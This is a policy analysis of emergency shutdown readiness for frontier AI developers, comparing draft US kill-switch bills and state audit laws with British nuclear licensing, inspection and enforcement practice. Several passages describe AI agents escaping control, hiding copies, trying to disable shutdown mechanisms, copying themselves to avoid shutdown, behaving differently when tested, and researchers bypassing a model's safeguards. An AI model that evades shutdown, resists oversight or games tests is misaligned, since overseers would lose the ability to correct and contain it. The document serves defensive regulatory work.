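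|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Written triggers for each step, from slowing one agent to stopping them all | Staff argue about thresholds during an attack |
| Authority to act | An engineer on call at all hours who can stop any agent without asking a manager | The agent keeps running until an executive wakes up |
| Revocable credentials | Separate credentials for each agent, which expire within an hour | Cancelling a shared password stops other work, so staff put it off |
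| Separate communications | Phones and messaging that don't use the company's network or login system | The agents read the plan to stop them |
| Preserved records | Logs copied continuously to storage that no agent can alter | Nobody can establish which agents were involved |
| Fallback models | An earlier model or ordinary software, ready to take over essential services | A shutdown harms customers, so the company delays it |
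| Trained staff | Enough people to keep the response going for several days | The plan depends on two engineers, and one is on holiday |

**Authority** to order a stop is probably the cheapest item to provide and the easiest to get wrong. An engineer may fear losing their job if they halt a training run costing millions of dollars and the alarm turns out to be false. The developer should therefore promise in the procedure not to punish anyone who orders a stop in good faith. Restarting should be harder than stopping and should require approval from a senior person who was not under pressure to finish the work.

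Credentials that expire are useful because an agent loses its access within the hour even if an emergency command to cancel that access doesn't get through. British nuclear inspectors rank safeguards that need no action above those that do, and expiry comes close to the top of their ranking. But the system that issues the credentials must be highly reliable, since a fault in it would stop legitimate agents as well. Expiry also doesn't stop an agent from using passwords it has stolen.

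Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. Deleting 1,200 agents would end their activity but might erase their working memory, which investigators would need to find out what the agents had planned and what they had left behind. The Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve its model weights and activity data, but only once the Secretary had issued an order. A readiness duty would need to apply from the start. The better procedure is to cut the agents' connections, save their state, and then shut them down, though the company may have to give up some evidence when seconds matter.

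A licence condition could bring these points together. The draft below is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill.

> *Illustrative condition on emergency readiness*
>
> 1. From the start of training, the licensee shall be able to stop every running copy of every model it controls, including copies in testing, in internal use and in other companies' data centres.
> 2. The licensee shall make and implement adequate arrangements for recognising an emergency, ordering a halt, revoking access, communicating securely, preserving records and maintaining essential services.
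> 3. No AI system shall be able to alter or disable the equipment used to stop it.
> 4. The licensee shall treat any unauthorised effect on an outside system as an emergency, even if it began in a test.
> 5. If any of this equipment stops working, the licensee shall repair or replace it within the period the regulator has approved, or stop the work that depends on it.

Paragraphs 1 and 4 close the gaps that the Hugging Face attack exposes in the Kill Switch Act. Paragraph 3 is the hardest to satisfy because developers increasingly use AI to write and maintain their own software. They would have to keep AI systems away from the shutdown controls or find reliable ways to check any AI-written code in those controls.

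### Where readiness stops helping

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot shut down. SB 1047 accounted for this by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act would probably not cover a developer that only published weights, because the draft refers to models offered through an interface, a hosted service or something similar. However, CISA would have to consider how developers make weights available when it revised the definitions.

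The Commons committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap, and expects open-weight models, many of them from Chinese developers, to spread because they are cheap and easy to use. Emergency equipment cannot reverse a release, so a regulator worried about this has to act beforehand, for example with a hold point. Emergency equipment cannot reverse a theft either, so the ability to shut a model down depends partly on the security of its weights.

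A shutdown can itself do harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could lose, with little warning, a service they rely on. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, where fallback models matter most.

Suppose an alarm suggests that an agent will cause $2 billion of damage. Shutting the model down would prevent all of it but cost customers $50 million. Slowing the model would prevent 60% of the damage and cost $5 million. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

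- shut down: 50
- slow down: 5 + 0.4 × 2,000 × p = 5 + 800p

Shutting down is cheaper when p is above 45 ÷ 800, or about 5.6%. If the company keeps an earlier model ready and this reduces the cost of a shutdown to $10 million, the threshold drops to 5 ÷ 800, or about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fallback both protects customers and lets the company justify a full shutdown on much weaker evidence, which is usually all it has in the first minutes.

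A fallback for an AI model works only if it doesn't share the model's fault. An earlier version of the same model may have the same hidden flaw, and an agent that has taken over the servers may be able to interfere with both versions. For the most important services, ordinary software or a manual procedure would be a safer substitute, even if it were much slower.

The halt mechanism can also be attacked. An outsider who obtained the shutdown credentials could switch off a service that millions of people use, or threaten to do so for money. An AI agent could try to disable the mechanism itself. The German broadcaster DW reports concerns that models may one day be sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Lieu's office, says that advanced models in controlled tests have already tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves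 elsewhere to avoid shutdown. Such tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

Requiring three people to approve a shutdown makes sabotage by an outsider harder, but it slows the response to an escaped agent. Giving every engineer a shutdown switch speeds up the response but makes sabotage easier. A compromise is to let one person cut an agent's network access, which is easy to reverse, and require two people to shut down a service that the public depends on. The developer could keep the controls on separate hardware that no agent can reach, with another switch at the data centre in case an attacker takes over the first.

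## How can a regulator tell that a safety procedure works?

A regulator has to find out whether a written safety procedure exists, whether staff follow it, and whether it works. Staff may ignore a good emergency procedure, or follow one exactly and still fail to stop the accident. The American state laws on frontier AI deal mainly with documents. Illinois will add a check on whether developers follow them, but none of these laws requires anyone to watch an emergency shutdown.

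### From the document to the result

A developer's procedure might give engineers 60 seconds to stop every agent after an alarm. An inspector can confirm that the procedure exists and is up to date by reading it, and can tell whether engineers follow it by comparing the times of alarms and shutdown commands in the logs. But even if engineers send the command within ten seconds every time, it might not reach agents in a rented data centre. The inspector would discover this only through a test that counted the agents still running after the command.

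Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sample a company's documents, practice and results. ONR's *Licence Condition 24* guide covers operating instructions, the written steps for work that may affect safety. Inspectors check that the instructions are current, that someone is responsible for them, and that the company is managing any backlog of documents awaiting review. They also sample amended instructions to check that the company assessed the changes for safety.

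Inspectors check whether staff follow the instructions by reading logs for signs of non-compliance and questioning the people involved. They also walk or talk through parts of an instruction where staff use it. This might reveal that workers rely on an old printout, or that a step is impossible in protective gloves. Inspectors ask staff what they would do if they found a mistake in an instruction. Their checks also cover contractors whose work may affect safety.

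Condition 26 requires suitably qualified people to control and supervise work that could affect safety. ONR's *LC 26* (2025) guide treats how a company carries out its supervision arrangements as the "greater test", even if its paperwork is comprehensive. Inspectors talk to workers and several levels of management, and watch jobs in progress. The guide also suggests that supervisors ask their team, before an unusual job, what the worst outcome would be and how they would deal with it. An inspector can learn more from hearing the answers than from signed training forms. A routine visit samples only one or two areas of work, such as maintenance or decommissioning, so a good result is weak evidence about the rest of the site.

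It is harder to judge whether an instruction would achieve its purpose. An instruction that everybody follows may still allow something the safety case forbids, so inspectors compare the two and can ask a specialist in fault analysis to help. This comparison depends on the safety case being right. Tests of the equipment and rehearsals of the emergency plan provide more direct evidence.

### What inspectors look for in the records

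Condition 25 requires the licensee to keep adequate records of the operation, inspection and maintenance of any plant that may affect safety. The records must include the amount and location of all radioactive material on the site. ONR can require the licensee to record further details and to hand over extracts.

ONR's *LC 25* (2025) guide tells inspectors to look in the log for recurring alarms, equipment that fails soon after maintenance, and unclear entries. Inspectors also check whether the log contains incidents they already know about. If one is missing, they have reason to doubt the rest of the log. The records can also serve as evidence in a prosecution.

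A similar condition for AI could require a list of every running agent, where it is running and what it can access. The regulator would need an independent figure to check the list against, which computing bills could provide. If a developer lists 900 agents but pays for enough computing to run 1,200, someone should find out what is using the rest.

Condition 7 requires arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents. The October 2026 edition of ONR's *LC7* guide emphasises "high potential" events, which did little or no harm but could have been serious in slightly different circumstances. Inspectors check that the company has looked for organisational failures behind such an event as well as its immediate cause. They don't accept "human error" as the root cause unless the investigators understand what led to the error. They also check that the company finishes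 the resulting repairs and other corrections, and looks for patterns among minor incidents.

An AI agent that reached an outside server and did nothing there would be a high-potential event. The agent's developer would probably not have to report it in Illinois, because the state defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

Under the notification procedure published by ONR (2025), British nuclear licensees must also report within a week anything that could significantly compromise their emergency arrangements, and any significant failure to comply with arrangements made under a licence condition. A fuller report normally follows within 60 days. A similar duty would require AI developers to report a broken shutdown control even if no agent had misbehaved, so the regulator could act before the control was needed.

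### Ordering another test

Under Condition 29, ONR can require tests, inspections or examinations of any plant beyond those in the licensee's maintenance schedule (ONR, *LC29*, 2026). ONR must consult the licensee first. The licensee must then carry out the work and send ONR the results as soon as practicable.

The power to order unscheduled tests would be valuable to an AI regulator because one company's accident can reveal a weakness that others share. If a developer found that its agents could survive a shutdown by leaving instructions for later copies, the regulator could order every other developer to test for the same weakness. Without this power, the regulator would have to ask them to test voluntarily or wait for their next scheduled tests.

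Condition 29 is a limited model because the licensee carries out the test itself and gets some warning from the consultation. The condition also covers only "plant", while staff rehearsals come under the emergency condition. An AI version should cover equipment and staff together, because a shutdown depends on both, and should let the regulator watch the test.

### Who could check an AI developer?

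Several arrangements would give outsiders a view inside frontier developers. They differ in how much of that view the developer controls.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who pays? | What access does the checker have? | May it witness an emergency drill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit (SB 315) | Compulsory every year from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under security restrictions | The Act gives no express right |
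| California's verification organisations (SB 813) | Signed into law; voluntary | Probably the company that wants the assessment | Probably whatever the company agrees to | Probably only by agreement |
| California's auditor registry (AB 1405) | Signed into law | Probably whoever hires the auditor | Depends on the law or contract behind each audit | Depends on the law or contract |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | No law settles this | Whatever the developer grants | Only if the developer allows it |
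| Britain's AI Security Institute | Already testing models | The government | Whatever the developer provides | Only by invitation |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer. It checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must comply with its own framework, so if it promises quarterly shutdown drills, the auditor can ask for proof that they took place.

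The audit is weaker at checking results. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "materials" but didn't mention live systems, interviews or tests. An auditor could argue that good auditing practice requires watching a drill, but the developer could offer a written record of one instead. The audit also doesn't have to cover the separate section on incident reporting, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that had reported an incident late.

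California's SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, under what Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called a "voluntary flexible framework". Governor Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and signed AB 1405 the same day. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, explains that the bill's minimum standards were meant to apply to audits under any state statute.

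Together, the two laws could create a supply of trustworthy auditors, but they do less to create demand for them, because participation in SB 813's scheme is voluntary and SB 53 does not require an audit. A later law could require developers to choose an auditor from the registry.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company instead of visiting once a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same ("Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...", ANI, September 2026). Embedding evaluators could be the best of the arrangements for checking daily practice, because someone who sits near the on-call engineers can notice that they routinely silence an alarm, which an annual auditor might never see. But unless evaluators have a legal right of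 access, the company could exclude them from a sensitive meeting or end the arrangement after a critical report.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body with technical staff, and it does not need the developers' money. Its tests show what a model can do and can reveal weaknesses in a safeguard, but they do not normally show whether a company's night shift can stop an escaped AI agent. A company with something to hide can also decline to be tested.

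Congress is considering more demanding checks. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reporting among the leading proposals. The FRONTIER Act would come closest to testing results, because its verifiers would judge whether safeguards are adequate. Giving inspectors the right to order and witness drills would still help, since a safeguard can look adequate on paper and fail in use.

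### The Medicare delay and reporting clocks

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It took OpenAI at least 44 days to find out and then between 10 and 40 days to report, depending on when in August it found out.

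The time limit for reporting an incident can start when it happens, when the company learns of it, or when the company has classified it. The table applies several time limits to the dates of the Medicare incident, assuming that each rule covered it and required a report to the Australian government.

| Time limit | Latest date for the report | Change from what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days from the event | 28 June | OpenAI would have missed the deadline, because it did not yet know |
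| 24 hours from awareness | Between 2 August and 1 September | 9 to 39 days earlier |
| 72 hours from awareness | Between 4 August and 3 September | 7 to 37 days earlier |
| 15 days from awareness | Between 16 August and 15 September | Up to 25 days earlier; no change if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August |
| 7 days from classification | Depends on when OpenAI classified the incident | Possibly none |

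The 10-day reporting limit applies to certain injuries and dangerous occurrences at British nuclear sites. It works for injuries because employers usually hear about them quickly. If the deadline runs from the event itself, a developer cannot report an intrusion on time when nobody has noticed it, although the regulator can penalise the developer for being late. Such a deadline could still encourage developers to monitor their agents more closely.

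A reporting deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident discourages it from looking, because the clock never starts if it doesn't look. Regulators can fix this by also requiring companies to look for incidents. If OpenAI had been required to review its agents' outside connections within 14 days, and the review had caught the access, it would have known by 2 July. With a 72-hour limit, it would then have had to report by 5 July, 67 days before it actually did. Most of that gain comes from detecting the access sooner, so shortening the limit from 72 hours to 24 would matter much less than requiring the review.

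The event that starts a reporting deadline also matters. Most of ONR's time limits run from when the licensee confirms that an incident fits a reporting category, so a slow investigation can delay the start. ONR partly makes up for this by inspecting how licensees classify incidents. It also recognises that a licensee may have to notify it retrospectively if an investigation shows that an incident was more serious than it seemed. Illinois's 72-hour limit starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This is a better trigger for a new regulator, because a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion.

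Early reports are often wrong, as companies may object, but Illinois lets a developer amend its first report, and ONR separates the first notification from the fuller report. The owner of an affected system can change passwords and check for damage without waiting for a complete explanation.

Illinois' law would probably not have helped Australia, however short its reporting deadline, because it defines a reportable incident so narrowly. Even if an incident qualifies, the report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. They may pass it to the federal government and other American officials, but the Act does not mention foreign governments. A developer should have to tell the owner of an affected system directly, wherever the owner is.

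### Can a company pass the checks without being safe?

Auditors who depend on a company for their income have a reason to go easy on it. Illinois forbids developers from tying an auditor's payment to the audit's results, which removes the most obvious form of this pressure. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the following year.

Changing this arrangement helped in a two-year trial with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described by Esther Duflo and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally, plants hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants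 then reduced their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than AI safety, so the effect might be smaller for AI audits. Illinois already has a way to pay for such a system, because its agency charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could let the agency choose the auditors and add their fees to that charge.

Announced drills have a different problem, because a company can repair its equipment and put its best staff on duty for the day. Suppose a shutdown control is out of order on one day in ten, but the company always fixes it before an announced drill. Announced drills would never reveal the fault. Twelve surprise checks a year would have about a 72% chance of detecting it at least once (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72), if faults on different days were independent.

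Surprise drills can disrupt customers, and staff may mistake one for a real attack. A regulator can reduce both risks by agreeing with the developer on a period of several weeks for the drill and telling only one or two senior people the exact time. It can also order small, frequent tests, such as stopping one randomly chosen group of agents, and save the full shutdown for a planned date.

Unlike pumps and valves, AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. This seriously weakens tests of a model's intentions, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem.

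It matters less for a test of containment, because cutting an agent's network connection shouldn't require its cooperation. Inspectors can also replace the agent with a program that specialists have written to resist shutdown in every way it can. A drill could still appear to succeed by stopping every agent on the company's list while missing a copy that an agent has hidden where the company does not know to look. Checking the list against computing use, as described above, would be one way to find that copy.

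Developers also have good reason to keep security details secret, because an attacker or an AI agent could use a description of the shutdown system to defeat it. Illinois therefore lets a developer redact the published audit report, require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, and restrict note-taking.

These restrictions protect the company's secrets but somewhat weaken the audit. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare this year's system with last year's. The developer could instead let the auditor take notes and keep them in a secure room for the next visit. Redacting the public report is reasonable, but under the Act officials also receive a redacted copy and have no clear right to see the whole report. A regulator that has to decide whether a shutdown system works needs to know which parts failed the test.

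## What happens when a safety-critical procedure is breached?

An inspector may find that a frontier AI developer's shutdown control is broken even though none of its agents has misbehaved. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, could stop a licensed company's work over such a breach alone. Under the American bills on frontier AI, officials would mostly have to wait for an incident or for evidence that a catastrophe is close.

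### Why act before any harm occurs?

ONR (2020) describes its ultimate purpose as making sure that companies control their risks and so prevent harm. If a regulator punishes only accidents, luck largely determines who is punished. Suppose ten developers each run agents for a year with a broken shutdown control, and one of them has an accident. All ten took the same risk, but the other nine would learn that they can neglect safety controls without being punished.

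The penalty for an accident may also have to be larger than a company can pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the broken control creates a 1 in 200 chance each year of an accident costing $20 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A penalty that applied only after the accident would have to be $20 billion to match this. If inspectors had an even chance of finding the fault each year, a $200 million fine for the breach would give the company the same incentive. A large developer could pay the smaller fine, and the regulator could impose it before an accident happened.

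Most breaches of a detailed procedure hurt nobody, so inspectors risk punishing trivial faults. Nuclear regulators deal with this by matching their response to the seriousness of the breach.

### How British inspectors choose a response

Until 2018, ONR used a general model for workplace safety that it had inherited from its parent body. Its chief inspector, Foy (2018), in *ONR Enforcement Management Model*, explained that the old model did not account for all of ONR's powers or the particular hazards of nuclear sites. The current guidance, ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, tells inspectors to deal with any immediate danger first. They then work through four steps:

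1. **Size of the risk.** The inspector considers the harm that the breach has caused or could cause, and the state of the safeguards against it. If the breach could kill somebody, for example, the risk is extreme when the safeguards are missing and substantial when they are only weakened.
2. **Benchmark standard.** The inspector asks how clearly the law or guidance told the company what to do. A "defined" standard prescribes the action, such as having at least seven people on a nuclear safety committee. An "established" standard sets a clear goal but leaves the method open. An "interpretive" standard only gives examples of what a company might do.
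3. **Baseline action.** The risk and the standard together determine the starting point, as the table shows.
4. **The licensee's record.** Earlier incidents, ignored advice or a deliberate attempt to save money by breaking the law can raise the response above the baseline. A good record cannot lower it.

| Risk | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice, direction or licence power; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence power; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence power |
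| Substantial | Notice, direction or licence power | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Advice | Advice |
| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

Finally, the inspector considers wider factors, such as the public interest, which can raise or lower the response. A senior inspector who chooses a response below the baseline must give written reasons, and someone independent checks them. The model guides inspectors' judgement but does not dictate the result.

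An AI regulator could use the same steps. If a developer's only means of stopping its agents had failed, the potential harm would be serious and there would be no safeguard against it, so the risk would be extreme. The regulator would start from a formal notice or direction, even if no agent had misbehaved.

If an independent second shutdown system still worked, the inspector might treat the protection as weakened and the risk as substantial. The baseline would be a notice or direction if the licence required the failed system to stop agents within 60 seconds, but a letter if it required only "adequate" arrangements. Goal-setting duties like the latter are easier to keep up to date, but under this model breaching one can bring a milder response.

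The British model may be too lenient about emergency plans. ONR's guidance lists them among "compliance and administrative issues", which have a scale separate from the one for safety risks. A site with no emergency arrangements would normally receive a notice or direction, but a site whose plan failed to address several of the more significant emergencies would normally receive only a letter. Ignoring the letter is not an offence, though it can lead to stronger action. An AI developer's plan that omitted escaped agents would be of little use if one escaped, so a regulator should assess that gap as a safety risk.

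### Condition 31 and the order to shut down

Under Condition 31 of the standard nuclear licence, ONR can direct the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process within a period that ONR sets. The licensee may not start it again without ONR's consent.

ONR can use the condition without showing that an accident has happened or is imminent, or even that the licensee has broken a rule. Its enforcement policy still commits it to act in proportion to the risk. ONR normally prosecutes a licensee that disobeys a direction. It can also use the power narrowly. Under an AI version, a regulator could stop the training of one model while the developer's chatbot stayed online.

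ONR has to justify stopping the plant while it is running, but the ban on restarting means that once the plant has stopped, the licensee has to show that it can restart safely. The licensee also pays for any delay.

British law also treats an order to correct a breach differently from an order to stop an activity. An improvement notice sets a company a deadline to correct a breach. The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, and an appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal decides. A prohibition notice stops an activity that could seriously injure somebody, and an appeal does not automatically suspend it. This is sensible because a company can usually dispute a correction without endangering anyone, but an appeal that let a dangerous activity continue could defeat the purpose of the order.

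Stopping work before it begins is easier still. Foy's guidance describes withholding permission as the ultimate sanction at a hold point. The new activity poses no actual risk yet, so inspectors only have to find that the safety case falls short of what they expect.

### A broken valve in Alabama

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks most problems at reactors by colour, according to how much they raise the yearly chance of core damage. An increase below 1 in 1,000,000 is green and one above 1 in 10,000 is red, with white and yellow in between. Some violations, such as lying to inspectors, do not fit this scale. The NRC gives these one of four severity levels, and the more serious violations can bring fines.

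In October 2010, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama tried to start a cooling system during a refuelling shutdown, and one of its valves failed to open. The valve had probably been broken for more than a year while the reactor ran normally. Nobody was hurt, but the plant might have needed the valve in some fires. In May 2011 the NRC rated the problem red, its most serious grade. The main consequence for the owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was a long programme of extra inspections.

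The NRC based its rating on the accident that could have happened, so the owner could not defend itself by pointing out that no accident had occurred. However, the rating took about seven months and relied on a detailed model of the plant's risks. An AI regulator has no such model, and it might have only minutes to decide whether to stop an agent. Rating breaches is more useful for deciding what should follow a breach than for deciding whether to halt the work.

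### Orders and appeals under the AI Kill Switch Act

Besides requiring a shutdown capability, the July draft of the AI Kill Switch Act from the US House of Representatives would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a company to take proportionate action, including a full shutdown.

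Under the draft, loss of control and the other events described earlier count as incidents even if nobody is hurt. Unintended conduct by a model would also count if it killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. In this respect the draft goes much further than the state laws. But a broken switch is not an incident, so the Secretary could not use the emergency power to stop the work of a developer whose controls had failed an inspection.

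A company could challenge an order, but the order would remain in force during reconsideration:

| Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider |
| Within five days of that request | The Secretary decides; if there is no decision, the request fails |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order |

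Keeping the order in force is reasonable, because an agent can do a lot of damage in five days. But it also means a company could lose a week of business to a mistaken order before any court reviewed it. The draft doesn't provide for an expedited hearing, an expiry date for orders, or a procedure for lifting them. The FRONTIER Act would make a provisional order expire after 45 days.

The draft also lacks Condition 31's ban on restarting. An order could presumably specify how long the model must stay off. If it did not, the company might shut the model down, confirm compliance, and restart it the next day.

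After giving a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine it up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency-order provisions. The Secretary could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could sue even if the violation was only about to occur. If a judge then ordered the company to stop and it disobeyed, it could be held in contempt of court.

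### Thirty days to repair a fault

A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a shutdown control fails on 1 March, and the company discovers the fault on 1 June and repairs it on 1 July. The company would have committed no violation and would owe no penalty, even though its agents ran for four months without a working shutdown control.

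If the repair took one more day, the defect would become a violation. The control would have been broken for 123 days, and at $2 million a day the maximum fine would be $246 million. Counting only from the day of discovery would reduce the maximum to $62 million. The draft does not specify which start date applies.

The grace period has a reasonable purpose. Complex software often has faults, and a company that expects a fine for each one may stop looking for them. But besides excusing the company from the fine, the draft makes a separate concession by allowing it to keep running agents without the control.

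A rule modelled on Condition 27, which forbids operation without working safeguards, would require the company to stop the affected work when it discovered the fault on 1 June. The company would already have been in breach since March, but the regulator could still waive the fine if the company had tested the control properly and reported the fault at once. The rule would also give the company a commercial reason to make the repair in two days instead of 30.

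The clause also causes a problem in emergencies, because it applies to the whole new section, including emergency orders. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and a software fault prevented the switch from working, the company could argue that the failure was a technical defect and that it had 30 days to correct it. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and they could prevent it by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

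### Would the fines deter a large developer?

A daily fine has to be compared with the company's daily revenue. "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says" (Reuters, August 2026) gives an annualised figure for the end of July. That figure is unaudited and comes from one unnamed source, so the calculation below is only a rough guide. The other column is for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the draft's minimum.

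| | $500 million a year | $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $1.4 million | $178 million |
| $2 million fine as a share of daily revenue | 146% | About 1% |
| $20 million fine as a share of daily revenue | 1,460% | About 11% |

The same fine could ruin the smallest company the Act covers and have little effect on the largest. Considering only the fine, a company with $65 billion in revenue would lose more by obeying an order that stopped more than 11% of its sales than by defying it.

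That comparison somewhat overstates the temptation to defy the order, because a halt also saves money on computing. If the company kept 40 cents of each dollar of sales after computing costs (an invented figure), a complete halt would cost it $71 million a day in profit. Defiance would then be cheaper than complying only if the order stopped more than about 28% of its sales. A well-known company would also risk contempt proceedings and the loss of its customers, so open defiance is unlikely.

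A more likely problem is that a company neglects its standby equipment. Suppose a proper testing programme costs $60 million a year, and a company that skips it would owe the maximum $730 million if officials found out. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is $36.5 million, so skipping the tests saves money. Doubling that chance to 10% raises the expected fine to $73 million, which is more than the tests cost. More frequent inspection would therefore help as much as a larger fine. The repair clause weakens both measures, because a company that fixes the fault within 30 days of its discovery might owe nothing.

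Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. On a turnover of $65 billion, the limit would be $1.95 billion, or about 98 days of the Kill Switch Act's higher fine. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the previous year's turnover would be much lower than the current run rate, which would reduce the maximum fine. The European limit is still the stronger deterrent to a short breach by a very large company, but a daily fine could exceed it if the company held out for more than three months.

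### Who may order a halt?

| Rule or proposal | Who decides | What they must find | Does a challenge delay the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 31 | ONR | The condition specifies nothing | Not automatically |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July draft | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Not during reconsideration |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk of very severe harm | The halt begins only when the judge orders it |
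| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Not unless an EU court suspends the measure |

The Commission can act against a model on the European market without going to court or waiting for an accident, but it would struggle to stop a training run in California.

Anthropic's draft bill would make a halt much harder to obtain. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The harm threshold, $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, matches California's. The draft would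 bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

Critics objected to both the procedure and the threshold. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim thought the draft would make a dangerous model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought the draft was weaker than that bill, but according to CNA he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done.

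The most detailed criticism comes from the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He says the government should halt a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. Commerce would also rely heavily on an evaluator the developer had chosen, because that evaluator might be the only outsider who could see inside the company.

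Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that a power to halt models is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, and accepts that the standard for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a developer's internal use of a model, which is an advantage over rules that cover only products on sale, as his critic acknowledged.

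Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the bill, mainly the provisions on which state laws the bill would override. Cimino wants the new wording to make clear that states could still regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He offered only further discussion about the power to halt.

His worry about abuse is legitimate, especially when the government and the company are already in dispute. A judge is also better placed than a minister to decide whether a long suspension is justified. But the draft asks the court to decide when officials have the least evidence and delay is most dangerous. It would be better to let officials order a short halt that expired within days unless a judge extended it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models*, a bipartisan group of senators discussed a similar idea in September, under which the government could block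 a model and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Congress has not advanced the idea.

The high threshold would remain a problem even with a faster procedure. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Commerce could have argued that agents beyond their developer's control posed a larger risk, but it would have had to prove this risk was imminent. As under the FRONTIER Act, a broken shutdown control would probably not meet the threshold by itself.

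### Nineteen days in June

The American government has already halted two frontier models without any law designed to do so. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

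The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards were meant to prevent. Officials feared that attackers could do the same. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do such work, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. A senior official told Politico that the government had used export controls as a last resort, after trying for hours to get Anthropic's cooperation.

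The suspension is strong evidence that officials can take a widely used model offline within hours, and that a large developer will obey. It is much weaker evidence that an agent trying to hide could be contained. Cutting off customers is simpler than finding every copy of such an agent, and the reported order restricted who could use the models without requiring Anthropic to stop running them.

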